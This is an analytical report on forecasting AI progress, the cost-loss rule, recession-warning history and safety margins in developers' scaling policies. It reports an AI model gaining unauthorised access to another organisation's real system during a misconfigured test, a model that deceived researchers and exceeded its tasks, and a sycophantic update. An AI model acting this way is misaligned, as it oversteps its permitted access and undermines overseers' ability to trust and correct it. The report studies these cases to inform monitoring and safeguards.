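*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecast when an Automated Coder would arrive, meaning an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would sooner give up its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. On 5 November, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a more advanced system, able to replace a company's human researchers as well, would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's dates had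 become at least two years earlier in less than three months.

In August, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. The forecasters calculate that METR's report implies a speedup of that size. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of a twofold acceleration, and 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7.

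A large surprise justifies a large revision, but this one depends heavily on an uncertain number. If the true acceleration were only 1.3, which would not have surprised METR, the same calculation would give a factor of about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues also used other evidence, such as Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI had automated, though they call METR's report the biggest single source. They could not say with confidence why their model had been wrong.

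Their revisions may resemble the economists' more than they first appear to. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Both had moved their dates earlier by August, and they did so again in November. Two moves in the same direction could mean that they revise slowly, or that they received two surprising pieces of news. An and colleagues could measure the economists' slow revision only because they had forecasts for more than a thousand country-years.

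Large panels have revised their forecasts slowly in some periods and quickly in others. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, LEAP asked the same experts to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological impact. Their average answer rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters moved about twice as far. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 2022 and 2023, surveyed AI researchers brought forward their date for machines that outperform people at every task by 13 years, from 2060 to 2047. The release of ChatGPT between those two surveys may have changed more minds than years of steadily rising test scores.

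### Getting the pace wrong and missing a jump

A forecast of next year's score can fail because the forecaster assumed the wrong rate of progress or because the score jumped suddenly. Choosing a better trend would have fixed much of the error in the time-horizon forecasts, but it wouldn't have helped anyone predict the month of a jump.

The Mythos result shows both errors. It was about one doubling above the previous record, or four and a half months of progress on the 131-day trend. The jump ahead of the trend was therefore at most four and a half months minus the time since the previous record. That is small, but the result covered most of the progress forecasters had expected for the rest of the year.

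A forecast can also be right about the level but contain no information about timing. The AI Digest forecasters predicted the FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 almost exactly. Murphy and colleagues note that the best score stood at 29 percent from August until at least 10 November. By Epoch AI's measurements, over half of the year's rise from 19 percent therefore came in the last seven weeks. A forecaster who expected a steady climb to the final score would have received the same grade as one who expected a late jump to it.

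Organisers rarely ask forecasters what path AI progress will take. Those running LEAP ask what level AI will reach by a fixed date, such as the end of 2027, or when it will reach a fixed level. They also asked experts to predict which of three scenarios the LEAP panel would say best matched AI progress in 2030, and the average expert gave 23 percent to the "rapid" one. AI could reach that scenario through a jump, a trend break or steady fast growth, so the figure doesn't show which of these the experts expected.

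One exception is a pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked directly about a trend break. The survey had 8 experts and 10 superforecasters suppose that AI matched top human researchers on a range of AI research tasks by 2027, and estimate how likely the rate of progress was to more than triple afterwards. Nobody can score their answers unless that condition comes true. The AI Futures model's figure of less than 4 percent is a more useful test because it applied to a specific size and date, and it was a clear miss if METR's central estimates are right.

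In the scored AI questions described here, forecasters predicted how well models would do on tests and how much money companies would earn. None of the questions was about propensity, such as how often the next model would cheat or deceive its users, so there is no track record for the kind of change described in the previous section as the hardest to extrapolate.

A question about jumps would have to state the trend in advance. An organiser could publish a line fitted to the last ten record scores and ask whether any model in the next six months will beat it by more than six months' progress. The correct answer would usually be "no", as with recessions, so the organiser would need to ask about many measures over several years to tell skill from luck.

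### What the scores leave out

Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI depends partly on which questions organisers chose. They tend to pick tests that current models mostly fail, since a nearly solved test makes a dull question. When models start at 2 percent, their scores have far more room to beat the forecast than to fall short of it. AI companies also work hardest on the tests that attract attention. The record on wider effects is more mixed. The AI Digest forecasters expected more public concern about AI than there was, while Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

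The score also depends on the method of grading. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who like Todd were grading their own work, got their 65 percent figure by averaging within categories of prediction first. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 percent, and taking their median gives 84 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo explain why they prefer the first method, but a critic and a supporter of the scenario could each defend a different number.

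A test that models have nearly solved can no longer separate good forecasts from bad ones. Scores on FrontierMath had passed every median in the LEAP table by September 2026, so the remaining years of that question will add almost no evidence about forecasting skill. Some of the last few points may be unreachable, since Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2 percent of the problems. The tests replacing FrontierMath are much harder. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a set of 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. Cotra doubts that METR can build tasks long enough to measure a time horizon of 100 hours, and if nobody can, her revised forecast will never be scored.

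Hindsight makes unwritten forecasts useless as evidence. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains about people who respond to each new achievement by insisting that nobody ever doubted it, although they had doubted it themselves. Forecasters can also misremember a vague worry as a prediction. Todd could check his LEAP forecasts against the numbers he had submitted. His March 2025 article described what a continued trend would mean by the end of 2026 but gave no probabilities, so he had to judge for himself which claims were on track. He counted about three that were and "three or four" that were too slow.

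## Hedging against shifts that cannot be forecast

People who can't count on a warning can still work out how much protection to buy. Meteorologists use a simple formula for this, the cost-loss rule. Protection is worth buying when

chance of the event > cost of acting ÷ loss avoided

A fruit grower who can save a crop worth 100 by spending 5 on heaters should light them whenever the chance of frost is above 5 percent. This rule often favours taking precautions against an event that will probably not happen.

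### What recession warnings were worth

We can use the counts from An and colleagues to estimate the monetary value of the consensus forecasts. As an invented example, suppose a recession year costs a country 100, while a year of protection costs 5 and prevents the whole loss.

| When the country buys protection | Average cost per year |
|---|---|
| Never | 11.7 |
| Every year | 5.0 |
| After a recession forecast in April of the year before | 11.4 |
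| After a recession forecast in October of the year before | 10.8 |
| After a recession forecast in April of the same year | 5.7 |
| After a recession forecast in October of the same year | 3.3 |
| Only in actual recession years (a perfect forecast) | 0.6 |

Countries that followed the earliest forecasts would have paid 65 for protection after 13 warnings and lost 14,800 in 148 unprotected recessions. Over 1,306 country-years, the total cost averages 11.4 per country-year, only slightly less than if they had never bought protection.

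The year-ahead forecasts save so little because they should not change the decision. The chance of a recession was 38 percent after a warning and 11.4 percent after a forecast of growth. Protection costs 5 percent of the loss it would prevent, which is below both figures, so the country should buy it either way. The forecasts would matter only if protection cost between 11.4 and 38 percent of that loss. Even at the most favourable cost, about 11.7 percent, following them would save only 2.6 percent as much as perfect forecasts would, a share equal to their score on Peirce's measure.

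The October forecasts of the same year perform best, assuming that protection bought in October still prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the average cost rises to 7.8, and the country would do better to buy protection every year. Protection bought in October has to prevent about 81 percent of the loss to do as well as buying it every year.

Standing protection is therefore better than waiting when its burden is small compared with the expected loss and the damage comes quickly or can't be undone. Theft of a model's weights, or parameters, fits this description because no later response can get them back. Fast detection with a fast response is better than either standing protection or waiting when most of the damage would come after the response takes effect. This is often true of changes in an AI model's behaviour. A developer may need only a few hundred runs to detect a rise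 in cheating, and it can then withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update.

The base rate of trend breaks in AI is very uncertain, with the earlier estimate ranging from about 1 to 55 percent a year. The chance of harm is lower, because not every break would cause a loss. But uncertainty about the rate is a poor reason to delay protection. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the yearly risk of a harmful break is 30 percent, and otherwise no risk, should use an overall risk of 6 percent. If protection costs 5 and a harmful break would cause a loss of 100, protection is justified at any risk above 5 percent.

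### How economies protect themselves

Governments already have some protection against recessions that nobody predicted. When people lose their jobs, they claim unemployment benefits and pay less income tax, which supports their spending before any committee has recognised a recession. Economists call these measures automatic stabilisers. False alarms cost little because the money goes only to people whose income has fallen.

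Banks hold capital, which is money from shareholders, to absorb future losses whatever their cause. Under the Basel III international agreement, regulators can require an extra buffer in good times, normally up to 2.5 percent of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. They usually give banks up to a year to build the buffer but can release it immediately. Regulators had not built the UK's buffer with a pandemic in mind, but in March 2020 the Bank of England cut it from 1 percent to zero so that banks could keep lending.

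Sahm's rule would start payments without waiting for politicians to agree that a recession has begun. A false alarm like the one in 2024 would send money to many households that don't need it, but that expense is limited compared with the harm from months of delay in a deep recession.

An automatic response can still come too late if it depends on official output figures. Zarnowitz and Moore (1986), in *Forecasting Recessions Under the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Law*, examined a 1985 US law that required the government to phase out its budget deficit by 1991. Spending cuts could have deepened a recession, so Congress included a procedure for suspending them. The procedure could start if government economists forecast that output would fall for two quarters in a row, or if official figures showed growth below 1 percent in each of the last two quarters.

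The second trigger would have gone off an average of eight months after the peak, based on the figures available at the time. The recessions lasted eleven months on average, so the cuts would have continued through most of a typical downturn. Suspending them late might also have overstimulated the economy during the recovery.

The forecast trigger was faster but less reliable. A survey of forecasters signaled the four recessions that began between 1969 and 1981 about three months after the peak, on average. But it also repeatedly predicted a recession in 1979 that did not arrive that year. The House of Representatives had also proposed a trigger based on unemployment, but Congress dropped it from the final law. The unemployment rate has advantages, Zarnowitz and Moore note, because the government does not revise it and the public understands it.

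They had also developed a system with three levels of warning, based on an index of leading indicators and another of current activity. The first level gave very early signals that were often wrong. The third came two or three months after the peak on average and seems to have produced no false alarms. A government could take cheap, reversible steps at the first level and save expensive measures for the third. It would also need a rule for stopping, which the 1985 law lacked. If the government had waited for two quarters of growth before ending a suspension, it would have recognised recoveries about eight months late.

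### Safety margins and test intervals

An AI developer can allow for late detection by acting well before its models reach a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, included such a margin in 2023. Tests of its models had to leave a sixfold buffer below the danger threshold, measured in effective compute, which counts both computing power and improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Anthropic had to repeat the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute or every three months.

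According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six in October 2024 and dropped the fixed buffer. It explained that testing every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequency over thoroughness, and that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

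The first reason describes a real trade-off. The second is less convincing, because uncertainty about how much margin is needed usually calls for a larger one. The policy gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer would last about ten months, or about five if progress were twice as fast. Tests every three months would leave nearly seven months to respond at the normal rate and nearly two at the faster one. With tests every six months, a model progressing at the faster rate could cross the threshold before the next scheduled test, unless the fourfold compute rule prompted an earlier one.

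Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The 30 days run from the determination, so they don't limit how long the company may take to notice the risk.

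The size of a margin follows from the longest time that could pass between crossing the trigger and having safeguards ready:

margin = 2^((test interval + detection delay + response time) ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a developer expects harm from models with a time horizon of 100 hours. It tests every 90 days, takes 30 days to interpret the results and needs 60 days to introduce new safeguards. In the worst case, a model crosses the developer's threshold for acting just after a test, and the safeguards are not ready until 180 days later. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, it grows 2.6-fold in that time, so the developer should set the threshold at 39 hours.

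| Change from the first case | Total delay | Margin | Act at |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 days | 2.6 times | 39 hours |
| Test every 180 days | 270 days | 4.2 times | 24 hours |
| Detection takes 210 days | 360 days | 6.7 times | 15 hours |
| Progress is twice as fast | 180 days | 6.7 times | 15 hours |
| Test every 180 days and progress is twice as fast | 270 days | 17 times | 6 hours |

A detection delay of 210 days is realistic. In January 2026, during a cybersecurity test, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real computer system. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test. Anthropic discovered the incident only in August (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three similar incidents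 but missed this one. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

The table assumes smooth growth. To allow for a jump of one doubling, roughly the size of the step to Mythos, the developer would have to double each margin, and in the first case it would act at 19 hours. Measurement error would also lead a cautious developer to act earlier. The range around Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon reached 66 hours, so a developer that acted when the top of the range passed the trigger would have acted in February 2026, even with the smallest margin in the table. If progress is fast and measurements are poor, a safe margin requires acting immediately, which amounts to keeping protections in place at all times.

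### Tests before use and staged release

Testing a model before public release doesn't protect the company that built it, because its staff may already have used the model for months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a review process before internal deployment, and lists among its limitations that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". An internal review of each new model can catch a large jump but offers less protection against a trend break.

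A staged release limits the harm from anything the tests miss. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, publishing progressively larger versions over nine months. A company can also give a finished model to a small share of its users first. In the earlier example, a service gives a billion answers a day, of which one in a million is harmful. If staff take two days to notice and withdraw the model, it produces 2,000 harmful answers after a full release but only 20 after a release to 1 percent of traffic. A limited release works less well for rarer behaviour because the first case takes longer to appear. If one answer in a billion is harmful, that would take 100 days on average at 1 percent of traffic.

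The clearest recent case of a company stopping a release is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI's researchers found in internal tests that the model tried to deceive them and acted beyond its assigned tasks. The model was also expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, so a forecast of its capability alone would have given no reason to expect these problems.

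OpenAI didn't need to predict the change in behaviour because it could test the finished model. Cancelling the release probably did the company little harm, since it had a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market by November. But one cancelled release doesn't show how reliable the tests are, because outsiders don't know how many models with similar faults have passed them. The model was also already running inside OpenAI when the tests revealed the deception.

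### A trigger based on expected progress

Either an observation or a forecast can trigger Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, as with the 1985 budget law. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it can "observe or expect" progress at twice the fastest extended rate it has seen without significant help from AI. The second route also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

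*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's share prospectus. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build rather than on what it had observed from current models. In a document about its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold.

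Relying on expectations makes sense when measurements lag, because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time benchmark scores show it. The observed rate was also too close to the threshold, a twofold speed-up, to show whether progress had crossed it. METR calculated from Anthropic's private August report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold. METR's later estimate for Anthropic had an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so no available measurement could distinguish 1.97 from 2.

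However, outsiders can't check the expectation. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing some evidence, including forecasts for future models. Zinner points out that the company did not specify which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Without a size and a date, nobody will be able to judge whether the declaration was correct or a false alarm.

The planned response costs fairly little, so a false alarm is more tolerable. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and complete logs of critical AI development work. AI would search these logs for signs of threats from staff and models. The company does not commit to pausing whenever it meets the threshold. Under the cost-loss rule, an uncertain forecast is enough to justify keeping better logs. However, these measures may prevent only part of the loss, and the company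 has said it is still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

### Safety that depends on limited capability

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR published their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The section argued that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers judged that the risk in July had probably been low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

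A sudden jump in capability would invalidate an argument of this kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 2 percent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe undetected by ordinary checks, a 10 percent chance of being misaligned in a way that would lead it to try, and a 50 percent chance of getting past the remaining safeguards. If these chances are independent, the overall risk is 0.1 percent. If the next model certainly has the ability and nothing else changes, the risk is 5 percent, fifty times as high. The company would then depend entirely on its alignment training and safeguards, the parts of the argument that the reviewers were less confident in.

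Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that an early safety argument may rely heavily on a model's limited capability. That is reasonable for weak models, because testing what a model can do is often easier than establishing how it is inclined to behave. But a developer needs to decide in advance when to stop relying on this argument. It could specify a capability level as the cutoff and have replacement safeguards working before its models reach that level.

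Outside assessors can help find weaknesses in such arguments, and preparing for their work is sometimes useful in itself. Anthropic discovered the transcripts of the January incident while assembling material to share with METR. How much assessors can contribute depends on their access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. Under an arrangement announced the same month, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can still require narrow redactions.

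Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. The company has now declared the threshold met but has not named a model that crossed it, so it isn't clear whether the requirement applies yet.

### Objections to hedging

Standing protection and early triggers can be worthwhile even though they will often turn out to have been unnecessary. In the recession example, a country that always bought protection would have wasted the money in 88 percent of years, but its total costs would still have been less than half those of a country that never bought it. If protection cost 15 instead of 5, it would be better never to buy it. Permanent security and monitoring may therefore pass the cost-loss test even if a permanent halt to AI development, which would also deprive people of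 its benefits, does not.

The threshold for acting also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose a safeguard costs a company 5 and prevents a loss of 100, but only 10 of that loss would fall on the company. The safeguard is worthwhile for society if the chance of harm is above 5 percent, but a company considering only its own losses would wait until the chance was above 50 percent. It could follow the cost-loss rule and still take far too much risk with other people's safety. Better forecasts would not remove this difference, which is a reason for regulation or legal liability.

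A second objection is that companies can move their thresholds. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two in March 2025. It rewrote the entire policy in February 2026, then revised the threshold again in April and July. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

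Some revision is unavoidable, because companies write thresholds before they understand the capabilities involved. The July change clarified that the threshold would not count as met if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI was making progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. This narrowed the threshold, but the company still declared it met four months later. A developer could make revisions easier to trust by reporting results under both the old and new definitions for a year, so that readers could see whether a threshold met under the old definition was no longer met under the new one.

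Competition is harder to deal with. Anthropic says it separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry because, if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the share prospectus, concludes that the company won't slow down alone. He also reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI helps build its own successors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR was assessing the company's own acceleration at the time.

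Anthropic commits to delaying development in some circumstances, including when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. That commitment depends on a forecast of rivals' next models, and such forecasts have a poor record. It would also rarely apply in a market like the recent one, in which the median leader on Epoch AI's index has stayed ahead for about seven weeks.

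Bank regulators faced a similar problem, because if one country demands more capital from its banks, they may lose business to foreign banks. Under Basel III, when one country raises its extra capital buffer, regulators in other member countries apply the same requirement to their own banks' lending there, normally up to the 2.5 percent limit. An AI trigger that applied to every leading developer would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of acting early, but governments would have to agree on what to measure and be able to inspect the companies' unreleased models.
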